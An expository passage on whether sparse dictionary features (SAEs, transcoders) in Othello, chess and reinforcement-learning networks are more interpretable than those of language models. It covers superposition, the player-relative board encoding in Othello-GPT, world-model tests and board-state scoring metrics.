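# Are the dictionary features of game-playing networks and agents more interpretable than those of language models?

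## Dictionary features and four meanings of "interpretable"

Sparse dictionary learning is a family of methods for breaking down a neural network's internal activity. A network that plays chess or continues a sentence computes with long lists of numbers, and a single number rarely has a meaning a person could name. A sparse dictionary rewrites each list as a sum of a few items from a large learned set, in the hope that each item stands for one concept, such as a knight on a certain square or a surname of Polish origin. Most recent work concerns language models, but some concerns networks that play games. In a game, a few lines of code can check whether a concept holds for a position, and no comparable check exists for English prose.

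One would therefore expect the features of game networks to be easier to interpret. Whether they are depends on how a network stores a board and on what "interpretable" means, because researchers use the word for several tests that don't always give the same result.

### Activations, directions and superposition

A neural network processes its input in layers. At each layer, and for each position in the input (a word, a move in a game record, a square of a board), it holds a vector of numbers, the activation. Many of the networks that matter here are transformers, the architecture behind language models. In a transformer every position has a running activation, the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write one layer as two additions, which in simplified notation are

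$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{pre}} + \text{attention}(x_{\text{pre}}), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}}).$$

Attention moves information between positions, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron, a block of neurons) processes each position separately. Each layer adds its output to the activation, so the activation at any depth is the sum of the earlier layers' outputs.

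The hope of splitting that sum into meaningful parts depends on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. If concepts 1, 2, … are present with strengths $x_1, x_2, \dots$ and have directions $W_1, W_2, \dots$, the activation is $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \dots$. In the classic example from word vectors, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) argue for the hypothesis partly from how neurons compute. A neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can detect a concept in a single step when the concept lies along a direction.

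A space of 512 dimensions has at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions, and a network may well need to represent more concepts than that. In superposition, a network stores more concepts than the space has dimensions by using directions that overlap. Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to represent five concepts in two dimensions. When the concepts were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. The overlap causes interference, in which an active concept makes its neighbours appear faintly active too.

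*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the smallest worked case. It stores two independent yes-or-no concepts $f_1$ and $f_2$, each true with probability $p$, in one number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. A value of 1 means that only the first is true, and −1 means that only the second is. The code fails only when both are true, which happens with probability $p^2$, because they cancel to 0, the same value as when neither is true. A readout that uses the positive part of $h$ for one concept and the negative part for the other explains a share $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each concept's variance, or about 95% when $p$ is 0.05. The best linear readout explains half, however rare the concepts are. A poor linear readout is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing.

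Superposition is also the usual explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, but Shi and colleagues point out another. If two concepts lie along perpendicular directions, each at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes, every neuron responds to both concepts even though the directions don't overlap and nothing is lost.

### The sparse autoencoder, the transcoder and the linear probe

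A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns to rebuild activations out of a large stock of directions while using only a few at a time. For an activation $x$, its encoder computes a strength for every direction in stock,

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big),$$

and its decoder adds the directions up in those proportions,

$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i .$$

$W_e$ is a matrix of learned weights, $b_e$ and $b_d$ are learned offsets, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so each strength is either zero or positive. A direction $d_i$ together with its strength $f_i$ is a dictionary feature. Training minimises

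$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f(x)\|_1 .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of all the strengths, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. A larger $\lambda$ gives sparser strengths but a less accurate reconstruction. The directions have a fixed length of one because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to match, without making the strengths any sparser. A common variant drops the penalty and keeps only the $K$ largest strengths. For both versions, people report L0, the average number of features active on one input.

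Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 features on chess and Othello activations of 512 numbers. The loss doesn't refer to chess or any other concept, so training can succeed by that measure even when a feature fires on something no player would recognise. A feature that fires on pinned bishops is therefore a finding about the network and its data. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for SAEs on language models, describe the extreme case, in which an infinitely wide dictionary with an L0 of 1 could in theory copy every activation perfectly and offer no insight.

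A transcoder has the same parts as an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. Its loss is $\|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z(x)\|_1$, where $\text{TC}(x)$ is its prediction and $z(x)$ is the list of its feature strengths. It therefore describes the layer's computation, whereas an SAE describes the layer's activations. This helps when tracing how an early feature affects a later one. For transcoders, Dunefsky and colleagues show that the direct contribution at a given position equals the early feature's strength times the dot product of its decoder direction with the later feature's encoder direction. That dot product depends only on weights, so it is the same for every input.

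They also compared how readable the two kinds of feature are. In a blind test on 50 random features of each kind from one layer of Pythia-410M, a small open language model, they found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features. The sample is small, but it gives no sign that transcoder features are less readable.

A newer reason for caution is that a transcoder can predict a layer's output well but compute it differently from the layer itself. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found that, across 13 public transcoders, a substantial share of the active features in late layers are close copies of single MLP neurons. The other features varied more between training runs and did not match the MLP's Jacobian, which describes how its output responds to small changes in its input.

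The linear probe is older and simpler than the dictionary. Researchers pick a concept, label a set of inputs by whether the concept holds, and fit a linear classifier from activations to labels. The attraction of dictionaries is that, unlike probes, they don't need the concept in advance. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that researchers used 64 probes, one per square, for the often-discussed Othello network. A successful probe shows that the information is present in linear form, but not that later layers use it. Shi and colleagues put such results near the bottom of a six-step scale of claims about a feature, which ends with a full account of the computation.

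### Three kinds of game network

Some game networks are built and trained like language models, but they learn from written records of games and predict the next move. Karvonen and colleagues used two such models, each with eight layers, eight attention heads and 512 numbers per activation. One learned from 20 million Othello games made of random legal moves. (In Othello, two players place discs on an 8×8 board and flip any enemy discs that they trap between their own.) The other learned from 16 million human chess games from the website Lichess. Neither model receives the board as input, but the chess model predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time. Together with earlier probing results, this suggests that it computes where the pieces are.

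Engines receive the board directly. The transformer version of Leela Chess Zero, an open chess program, takes each of the 64 squares as a separate input position and outputs move probabilities and an estimate of who is winning. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model plays at grandmaster level even without searching ahead. Its input already includes where the pieces are, so it is unsurprising that a transcoder feature in the first layer matches "the opponent's knight stands here" without a single error, and the concepts worth finding are threats and plans. Its features also fire on squares, whereas those of a transcript model fire at points in the move list, so precision counted per square is a different quantity from precision counted per game position.

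Reinforcement-learning agents learn from reward. An agent receives a grid (such as a maze or the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban) or the raw pixels of a screen, and picks one action per time step. Code can still record where the walls and boxes are. But researchers often want to know what the agent will do next, and the rules of the game don't determine that. The correct answer to that question has to come from the agent's later behaviour.

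### What "interpretable" can mean

*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026), a paper defending SAEs, defines an interpretable feature as one whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. This is a fair statement of the ideal, but researchers offer at least four kinds of evidence that a feature meets it, and a feature or dictionary can do well on one kind and badly on another.

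The strictest reading of the definition is a match with a named concept. In games the concept can be a board-state property, a yes-or-no fact that code can check, such as a knight standing on f3. Suppose a feature fires on 100 positions and 96 of them have a knight on f3, while the data contain 400 positions with that knight. Precision is the share of firings that are right, 96/100 = 0.96. Recall is the share of true cases that the feature catches, 96/400 = 0.24. The F1 score is their harmonic mean,

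$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.96 \times 0.24}{0.96 + 0.24} \approx 0.38 .$$

An ordinary average of the two numbers would be 0.60, but the harmonic mean stays close to the lower one. This feature fails as a detector of knights on f3 because it misses 304 of them. Still, when it does fire, there is a knight on f3 96% of the time.

Real features look like this quite often. Lin and colleagues list one, from their sparse substitute for an attention layer in Leela, that fires only on squares of the same colour as the player's own king. Its precision is 100% and its recall 8.6%, for an F1 of about 0.16. They attribute such low recall to feature splitting, where a dictionary divides one concept among several narrower features, so the human rule is broader than any of them. That is plausible, but the feature could also track an unrelated concept whose cases all happen to fall inside the rule, and precision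 and recall against one rule can't distinguish the two explanations.

A looser standard asks only that a short description predict when the feature fires. A person or, more often now, a language model looks at inputs on which the feature is strong and writes a sentence describing them, which is then tested on new inputs. This requires no catalogue of concepts. The knight feature might do well here if the right sentence were "a knight on f3 with the king already castled". The description has to be short because, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) note in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, the best possible description by precision and recall is always "the inputs on which this feature fires", which is useless despite its perfect score. However, simplicity is much harder to put into a formula than accuracy.

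A dictionary is complete if its features together carry the information that the network holds. Makelov and colleagues test this on a task in which GPT-2 Small, an early language model, has to finish a sentence with the one name that has appeared only once. They replace the model's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions and measure how much worse the model performs. They also test the model with the reconstruction removed, leaving only an average plus whatever the dictionary failed to capture. Games allow a more direct test, which is to try to rebuild the board from the active features. This can work even though the knight feature has a recall of only 0.24, provided that other features fire on the remaining 304 positions. Of the two scores that Karvonen and colleagues devised, board reconstruction combines every feature with a precision of at least 95%, while coverage measures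 only the best single feature for each property.

The last standard is control. If a feature's description is right, changing the feature should change behaviour as the description implies. Raising a "knight on f3" feature in a transcript model should make knight moves from f3 more likely without affecting the other pieces. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a survey, ranks tests of this kind as the most rigorous. Lin and colleagues run them on Leela by subtracting a feature's contribution from the residual stream and recording how the probability of a given move changes.

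In practice, a description that predicts when a feature fires may not capture how it affects the output, and the clearest examples are in language models. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) shows a feature that fires on text about competition in business and finance but pushes the output towards war when amplified. The two are related (trade war, bidding war), but a description written from the inputs alone would miss the effect on the output, which is what matters for steering. Across the four language models tested, descriptions from top-activating inputs usually predicted firing better than descriptions from outputs did, but were generally worse at capturing the feature's effect. The gaps were often 15–30%. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes the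 opposite case, a feature that makes a model produce words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of inputs.

### The case for games, and the objection from the rulebook

Karvonen and colleagues present board games as a middle ground between toy data and natural language. With toy data, researchers know every concept because they planted them, but the network is artificial. Networks trained on natural language are real, but nobody can list the concepts a good dictionary should contain. A chess model trained on transcripts of human games has no planted concepts, yet a program can verify statements such as "there is a knight on e3" and "the bishop on f5 is pinned". Piece placement alone gives 8 × 8 × 12 = 768 such statements in chess and 128 in Othello.

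*Chessformer* (2026) makes a stronger claim than earlier work. Its chess architecture also treats each square as a separate input position, and the paper calls its transcoder features highly interpretable, saying that many match forks and pins and fire on the squares involved. It illustrates the first 20 features of each layer, out of 8,192 features in all, with the board positions that activate each feature most strongly. These examples don't show whether a feature has the same meaning when it fires more weakly.

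The objection is that a rulebook describes the game and not the network. Karvonen and colleagues concede that their scores are sensitive to what the researcher expected to find. Their features typically track the player whose turn it is, as in "my king is pinned", rather than a colour, as in "the white king is pinned", so scoring them against colour-based properties can make a good feature look bad. For example, an Othello feature might fire exactly when the disc on a given square belongs to the player to move, while the property used to score it is "that disc is black". If either player is equally likely to be on move and either colour is equally likely to hold the square, half of the feature's firings land on black discs, and it catches half of all black discs. Its precision and recall are both 0.5, no better than a coin toss, even though it tracks ownership perfectly. Karvonen and colleagues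 avoided this problem by using only activations from just before White's move.

Makelov and colleagues faced the same worry with language models. They admit that tests built on human-chosen attributes can miss a useful dictionary whose features don't match those attributes, but they answer that those attributes are the ones people want to read and control. That is a good answer for someone who needs to know whether a bishop is pinned, but a weaker one for someone who wants to know what the network has learned. Elhage and colleagues, in discussing how to define a feature, deliberately allow for features that humans might not understand. Peng and colleagues argue that the strength of SAEs is finding concepts that nobody specified beforehand, even where simpler methods do better with known concepts. If they are right, testing dictionaries against a list of known chess facts measures them on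 the task they are less suited to.

So a low score against the rules could mean that the dictionary missed a concept the network represents in the expected form, that the network represents it in some other form, or that the network does not represent it at all. A linear probe can partly distinguish these explanations. If a probe can detect the knight on f3 from the same activations, the information is present and linearly readable. But the direction the probe reads may still be a by-product of several others that the network uses separately, and checking this requires examining how the network represents the board.

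## Othello-GPT: a board encoded relative to the player to move

Researchers have studied how a board is stored more closely in Othello-GPT than in any other network. For about a year, the accepted view was that no linear probe could read the board from the network. A second team then showed that a linear probe could read it from the same network if the discs were labelled relative to the player to move instead of by colour.

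### The game and the network

Othello starts with two black and two white discs on the centre squares, and Black moves first. A move is legal only if it traps at least one enemy disc in a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. The game ends when no legal moves remain, and the player with more discs wins. Because discs can change colour repeatedly, a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds a square. A disc that Black placed at move 5 may be white after move 20 and black again after move 31.

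In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer to continue such lists. It is the same size as the Othello transcript model described earlier, with eight layers and 512 numbers per activation. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square outside the centre four. Each token is only an index, so nothing in the input marks C4 as a neighbour of B4. The main version also learned from 20 million random games, and a second version learned from about 140,000 championship games.

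On games held back from training, the top prediction of the network trained on random games was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the one trained on championship games and 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorization can't explain this, because the error rate was still 0.02% when the team removed every game that opens with C5, a quarter of the game tree, and retrained the network.

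### Black and white, then mine and theirs

Li and colleagues tested whether the network tracks the position by training probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the activations. The error of linear probes never fell below 20%, compared with about 27% on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer got down to 1.7%, against roughly 26% on the untrained network. The team concluded that the network represents the board, but in an essentially nonlinear way.

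They then tested whether the network uses the board representation that the probe detects. Starting from a real game, they adjusted the activation by gradient descent until the nonlinear probe's output was a board with one disc switched, and repeated the adjustment at each layer from the fourth upwards. If the network relies on this representation, its predicted moves should be the legal ones on the altered board. For a board with N legal moves, they compared the network's top N predictions with the legal moves and counted both false inclusions and omissions as errors. The adjustment reduced the average from 2.68 errors to 0.12 on 1,000 boards that legal play can reach, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on 1,000 boards that legal play cannot reach. The unreachable boards are the better evidence because no training game contains them.

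Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, reused the random-game network with new probe labels. Their linear probe classified each square as empty, holding a disc of the player about to move ("mine") or holding an opponent's disc ("theirs"). It was 99.6% accurate at its best layer.

| Probe | Labels | Lowest error, Li and colleagues | Lowest error, Nanda and colleagues |
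|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| One hidden layer | black, white, empty | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Linear | mine, theirs, empty | – | 0.4% |

The intervention also became simpler. Instead of running several rounds of gradient descent, it adds a multiple of the probe's "mine" or "theirs" direction to the residual stream at every layer. Switching a disc this way left 0.10 errors on average, compared with 0.12 for gradient descent and 2.72 with no intervention. Erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction left 0.02 errors, compared with 0.11 for gradient descent.

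### Why colour is an exclusive-or

Relabelling the discs from black and white to "mine" and "yours" changes no fact about the game, since anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate "mine" into a colour. A linear probe for colour fails because this translation multiplies two variables, whether the disc is "mine" or "yours" and whose turn it is (each coded as +1 or −1), and a linear probe can only compute weighted sums.

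Take one occupied square. Let $c = +1$ if its disc is black and $-1$ if it is white, and let $t = +1$ if Black is to move and $-1$ if White is. The disc belongs to the player to move exactly when the signs agree, so relative ownership is

$$o = c\,t,$$

with $+1$ for mine and $-1$ for theirs. Since $t^2 = 1$, multiplying both sides by $t$ gives $c = o\,t$. A network that holds $o$ and $t$ along two separate directions presents a colour probe with four points:

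| Ownership $o$ | Turn $t$ | Colour $c = o\,t$ |
|---|---|---|
| mine (+1) | Black (+1) | black (+1) |
| mine (+1) | White (−1) | white (−1) |
| theirs (−1) | Black (+1) | white (−1) |
| theirs (−1) | White (−1) | black (+1) |

The four combinations of a disc's owner ($o = \pm 1$) and the player to move ($t = \pm 1$) are the corners of a square, with black discs on one diagonal and white on the other. "White" is the exclusive-or of "theirs" and "White to move", so it is true when exactly one of them is. If a line separated the colours, $w_1 o + w_2 t + b$ would be positive at both black corners and negative at both white ones. Adding the values at the black corners, $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, cancels the weights and gives $2b > 0$. Adding the values at the white corners gives $2b < 0$, so no such line exists. Having 512 dimensions doesn't help unless the network also stores the colour separately.

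The argument also implies a rough error rate for the linear colour probe. Li and colleagues point out that whether a square is occupied is a linear function of the moves played, so a linear probe can identify the empty squares. In their data about 47% of squares are occupied. A probe that recognises every empty square and guesses the colour of the rest at random would be wrong on half of the occupied squares, or about 23.5% of all squares. Their linear probes had error rates of 20.4% to 23.1% across the eight layers, and the replication by Nanda and colleagues gave about 25%. The probes were recovering which squares had discs but little about the discs' colours.

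A hidden layer removes the difficulty. Two ReLU neurons are enough for each square, because

$$c = \text{ReLU}(o+t) + \text{ReLU}(-o-t) - 1$$

gives the right colour at all four corners. So the 1.7% error of the nonlinear probe fits a network that stores ownership and turn, with the probe doing the multiplication itself. The interventions by gradient descent would succeed on this account as well, since in any one position the turn is fixed and changing a disc's colour is the same as changing its owner.

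An SAE feature also applies one ReLU to one linear readout, so it can't compute an exclusive-or either, but it can compute a conjunction. A feature with strength $\text{ReLU}(o+t-1)$ fires only when the disc is mine and Black is to move. The disc is then always black, but the feature misses black discs when White is to move. With both turns and both owners equally common, its precision is 1 and its recall is one half, so its F1 score against "this disc is black" is 0.67, compared with 0.5 for the pure ownership feature in the earlier example. A second feature for "theirs, with White to move" fires on the remaining black discs, so the two features together identify black discs perfectly.

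There is a fairly natural reason for the network to encode the board relative to the player to move. As *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) explains, a model that predicts every move in a game alternates between playing Black and playing White. If the discs are labelled "mine" and "theirs", one test for a legal move works for both sides, whereas labelling them by colour requires two versions of the test. The paper also found that the linear probe works even on an Othello model with a single layer. Consistent with this explanation, Nanda and colleagues found that some attention heads attend only to the moves of the player whose turn it is and others only to the opponent's moves, switching between odd and even positions as the game goes on.

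They describe the episode as a warning against projecting human preconceptions onto a network, and they doubt that "linear" and "nonlinear" are always properties of the network alone. For example, a neuron's value might be the square of the distance between two objects. Someone looking for distance would call the neuron nonlinear, but the square may be the natural variable for a network computing gravity, because Newton's law of gravitation uses the squared distance.

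### Nine of 180

The directions for "mine", "theirs" and "empty" were already established, so Othello-GPT was a fair and seemingly easy test of whether an SAE would find the same directions without labels.

In 2024 a researcher tried this in an informal experiment, with discouraging results. The researcher trained a new network with the Othello-GPT design on 640,000 games instead of 20 million, then trained an SAE with 1,024 features on its layer 6 activations, excluding the first and last few moves of each game. The labels were relative to the player to move, which avoids the colour problem. Each of the 64 squares can be empty, own or enemy, which makes 192 possible classifiers. Linear probes did well on 180 of them, all except the 12 for the four centre squares.

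The measure was AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen true case higher than a randomly chosen false one. Chance is 0.5, and a score above 0.9 counted as good. By that standard, single SAE features matched 9 of the 180, and all nine detected whether a square was empty. This is easy to detect because a square is empty until its token appears in the move list. The best feature for an occupied square scored 0.86, on a corner, where a disc can never change colour. The best away from the corners scored 0.83.

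One objection was that the network was weak. It predicted illegal moves about 5% of the time, 500 times as often as the original, and the probes on it were wrong about 10% of the time. The researcher replied that probes could still find the directions, so an SAE that couldn't was missing something real. Another group then reported extremely similar results from SAEs of various sizes and sparsity levels trained on the original network, also at layer 6. The group never published a full account, but its report makes the weak network an unlikely explanation for the first result.

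The choice of layer and design mattered more. The first SAE used the same weights for encoding and decoding. The count rose to 33 of 180 with separate weights and activations from earlier layers. Another researcher working on the original network also found more single-square features in the middle layers, while late-layer features tended to describe several neighbouring squares together. By the last layers the network has to determine which moves are legal, and single discs matter less.

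The most serious objection was that the SAE's features might represent combinations of squares instead of single squares. Suppose "C3 is mine" and "C4 is mine" lie along perpendicular directions of length one, and both are true. Two separate features reconstruct the activation exactly with strengths of 1 and 1, for a sparsity penalty of 2. One combined feature, pointing halfway between them, also reconstructs it exactly, but with a strength and penalty of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. If such pairs occur often enough, SAE training favours using a feature for the pair. One feature in the experiment looked like an extreme case. It fired when the five squares from F2 to F6 all held discs of one colour, and more weakly for the same pattern one column over. A person can easily understand that feature, but it is missed when counting only features that classify single squares. The natural test is whether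 a few features together can classify a square. The researcher agreed that this problem was plausible but had not tested for it. Nobody had checked whether the network still predicted legal moves when the SAE's reconstruction replaced its activations, which matters because the SAE left 17% of the variance unexplained.

Another complaint was that nobody can choose the concepts a network uses. The researcher agreed, and thought this made the result more interesting. A network may use concepts that people understand, while an SAE may return a different set of features that people also understand.

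The result shows that we shouldn't expect one dictionary feature per fact, even when the facts are linear and known, but it doesn't show that the dictionary lost the board state. Othello also suits sparse methods poorly, because exactly 64 of the 192 statements are true in every position. This SAE had about 122 features active at a time, enough to represent all 64 separately, but nothing in its loss favours splitting the board by square. Later dictionaries did considerably better on scores that allow for combinations of features, and other researchers have since split the probe directions into a component for the square and one for the colour.

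### Whether the network works from the board

All these tests treat the board's current contents as the correct answer. The interventions support this choice, but Nanda and colleagues also found that the network represents information beyond the current board. Linear probes can read which discs the latest move turned over, with an F1 score of about 97% at the best layer. Subtracting the "flipped" direction for one such disc pushed the predicted moves towards those for the board without that flip, cutting the errors from 1.69 to 0.49. A dictionary feature for freshly flipped discs would therefore describe the network correctly, but it would get no credit in a test that checks only the board's current contents.

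From about move 30, the correct set of legal moves is often readable at an earlier layer than the full board, and in some positions the full board never becomes readable. This is the reverse of what we would expect if the network first worked out the board and then the legal moves. The network is plausibly using shortcuts, because late in the game most squares are full and a larger share of the empty ones are legal moves. The board still matters, since switching discs after move 30 changes the predictions as it should (0.11 errors against 1.99). The team suspects that several mechanisms run in parallel.

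Another worry is how much a successful probe can establish. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) use only the sequences a model accepts, not its activations. They treat the game as a set of states with rules for moving between them. Two move lists that lead to the same state must allow the same continuations, and two that lead to different states must differ in at least one continuation.

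Checking one move ahead can miss failures of both kinds. Their example is a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. A model that picks a column at random always makes a legal move as long as no column is full. With 1,000 rows, more than 99% of states have no full column, so the model's next-move accuracy is nearly perfect even though it has learned nothing about the grid.

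So they test longer continuations. They count a continuation as accepted if the model gives each step a probability above a small threshold, 0.01 in their main experiments. To test compression, they sample a state and two sequences that reach it, then look for continuations that the model accepts after one sequence but rejects after the other. There should be none. To test distinction, they sample two different states and check whether the model identifies the continuations that are valid from one state but not the other.

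Their clearest results come from transformers trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. For a model trained on shortest routes, a linear probe identified the current intersection 91% of the time and nearly every next turn was legal, yet the compression score was 0.10. A model trained on random walks had 99% probe accuracy and a compression score of 0.50. In both cases, a probe could usually recover the current location, but the model often treated two routes to the same place as if they led to different places. Forcing a random detour at 1% of turns also cut the shortest-route model's share of valid trips from 99% to 69%.

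Vafa and colleagues tested both of the original Othello networks. The championship network failed to group most pairs of openings that reach the same board, and it was also poor at telling apart openings that reach different boards. When the researchers forced unexpected legal moves on it, it immediately began making illegal ones. The random-game network did well on both tests, and its games stayed almost perfectly legal whatever moves were forced on it. Vafa and colleagues present this as a difference that older tests missed, but the original results already showed a gap. The best nonlinear probe had an error rate of 9.4% on the championship network and 1.7% on the random-game network.

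Probe studies and dictionary studies have mostly used the network trained on random games. Because that network passes the test, the board is a reasonable ground truth for scoring its dictionary features, but it is much less reliable for the championship network.

Part of the failure may have a more innocent explanation. Expert games carry information about the players, and the moves leading to a position may hint at how they like to play. A good predictor of human moves could therefore give a legal but unusual move different probabilities after two routes to the same board, and a fixed threshold could then reject the move after one route but not the other. The collapse under detours is harder to explain this way. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) calls such threshold parameters sensitive and proposes a test without one, although it also warns that probes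 can wrongly suggest that a network has a sound world model.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, from GPT-2 to Mistral and Qwen2.5, on two sets of Othello games, one random and one from championships. With the full random-game data, every model predicted illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. When asked to predict two moves in a row, the models trained from scratch on that data had error rates of 2.8% to 5.5%, and those trained on championship games 22% to 28%. Yuan and Søgaard then looked for a linear map from one model's final-layer activations to another's and measured how well the mapped vectors lined up. For GPT-2 and BART on random games, the average cosine similarity was 93%. They take this agreement between different architectures as stronger evidence for a shared model of the board than earlier probing gave.

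The similarity scores are weaker evidence than they look because they come from models trained on only 20,000 games. With that little training data, the models still predicted illegal moves in 24% to 38% of cases on the random-game data, so what they share is not yet a working knowledge of the rules. Two models can also agree because both track the recent moves, which are part of the input. The study doesn't test whether a model treats two move sequences that lead to the same board alike, so it doesn't overturn the result on the championship network.

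### One list of moves, two boards

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) deliberately made "the board" ambiguous by training networks the same size as Othello-GPT on mixtures of two games with different rules. In NoMidFlip, a move flips only the two outermost discs of a trapped line. In DelFlank, trapped discs disappear, and a move need only touch one of the player's own discs. A third variant, Iago, keeps the rules of Othello but scrambles which token stands for which square.

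Linear probes for "mine", "theirs" and "empty" worked for every game, so the relative encoding was present in all of them. In the mixed networks, the games largely shared the same directions. Probe directions for ordinary Othello had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 with those for NoMidFlip and about 0.67 with those for DelFlank. A rotation raised the DelFlank similarity above 0.90 in most layers, whereas rotating random directions gives about 0.68. For Iago, a single rotation raised the similarity from 0.03 to 0.98. A direction learned on one game also changed the predicted moves in another nearly as well as that game's own direction did.

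The difficulty is that ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip share a starting position and a rule for legal moves, so many move lists are legal in both games but lead to different boards. For these lists, the network seems to keep one common board plus a correction. The MLP in layer 4 writes a signal almost only on the squares where the two games disagree, and one attention head in layer 5 passes it on. Steering these components could shift the network from one rule set to the other. Among moves legal in only one of the two games, the share of probability on ordinary Othello rose from 0.48 to 0.68 with steering in one direction and fell to 0.01 with steering in the other.

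DelFlank games, by contrast, branch so widely that random play almost never stays ambiguous (legal under both rule sets) for long. Of 20 million training games, about 19,500 would still be ambiguous at move 5 and about 19 at move 10. On longer ambiguous move lists, the network mostly defaulted to ordinary Othello. Layer-5 probes recovered the Othello board with about 99% accuracy and the DelFlank board with about 67%, although the same DelFlank probes work well on typical DelFlank games. Both boards are correct under their own rules, but a dictionary scored against the DelFlank board on these lists would be penalized for discs that the network barely represents.

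Some of the weaker board remains, since steering at layer 2 towards DelFlank raised the probe's accuracy from 67% to 77%. Chawla and colleagues trained each network only once. They mixed the games in equal shares, so it is still unknown how a network treats a rule set that makes up a small fraction of its training data.

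## Chess and Othello transcript models: dictionaries scored against the rules

The experiment that matched 9 of 180 board facts in Othello-GPT, and later 33, counted a fact as found only if a single feature could classify it. Karvonen and colleagues used a similar score, called coverage, and added a second, board reconstruction, which allows features to be combined. They trained more than 500 SAEs on the Othello transcript model and more than 500 on its chess counterpart, all on the residual stream after the sixth of eight layers, where linear probes had already recovered the board well. Each SAE was trained on 300 million tokens. Training one took less than a day on a single GPU and scoring it took under five minutes, so the team could compare training methods across hundreds of dictionaries.

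### Which facts, and at which moments

The dictionaries are scored against a set of board-state properties, each a function that takes a board and returns 1 or 0. The 768 chess properties and 128 Othello properties mentioned earlier describe piece placement. For chess, the team added fourteen strategy concepts, chosen from their own knowledge of the game and from an earlier study of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. Twelve of these are single facts about the position, such as whether the player to move is in check, has a fork, or can capture *en passant* (a pawn capture that is legal only just after an enemy pawn advances two squares). The other two, threatened squares and legal destination squares, each need 64 properties, one per square, which brings the total to 140 strategy properties. Othello has no strategy properties because its model learned from random legal moves.

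The chess model reads a game as text, one character at a time, as in "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". At the "f" in "Nf3" the move is only half written, so the activations can't be compared with a definite board position. The team therefore scored activations at the full stop after each move number, when White is about to move. Because White is always the player to move at these points, "mine" and "white" refer to the same pieces, and the perspective doesn't change between turns.

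One feature the team found by hand fires for a black knight on e7 when White is to move and for a white knight on e2 when Black is to move. They read it as an enemy knight on the e-file, one square in front of the enemy's back rank. The feature appears to represent both colour and rank from the point of view of the player to move. If the team had scored both turns against "black knight on e7", all the e2 firings would have counted as errors. Scoring only positions with White to move avoided this, but the scores don't show how well the features describe positions with Black to move.

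The team also excluded pieces on their starting squares. Early in a game most pieces haven't moved, so their positions can be guessed from the move number alone. An SAE trained after the first layer, where probes find very little board information, had a reconstruction score of 0.52 with starting squares included and 0.01 without them. Probe scores fell only from 0.99 to 0.98 when the team excluded both starting and empty squares.

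### Coverage: the best single feature for each fact

A feature has a graded strength and a property is either true or false, so the comparison needs a cut-off. For feature $i$, the team measured the highest strength $f_i^{\max}$ it reached on a large sample and counted the feature as on when its strength exceeded a fraction $t$ of that maximum:

$$\phi_{i,t}(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f_i(x) > t\, f_i^{\max} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

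They tried $t = 0, 0.1, \dots, 0.9$. Coverage over a set of properties $\mathcal{G}$ is then

$$\text{Cov} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|} \sum_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \max_{t}\, \max_{i}\, F_1(\phi_{i,t}; g).$$

For each property, the measure takes the F1 score of the dictionary feature that classifies it best, then averages these scores across properties. The printed formula lets each property use its own cut-off, but the accompanying text describes a sweep that keeps the best overall score. In an example from Karvonen and colleagues' slides on the work, the best features score 0.99 for a white pawn on b6, 0.83 for a white pawn on b7 and 0.23 for a black queen on h7, and the average over the full list is 0.63.

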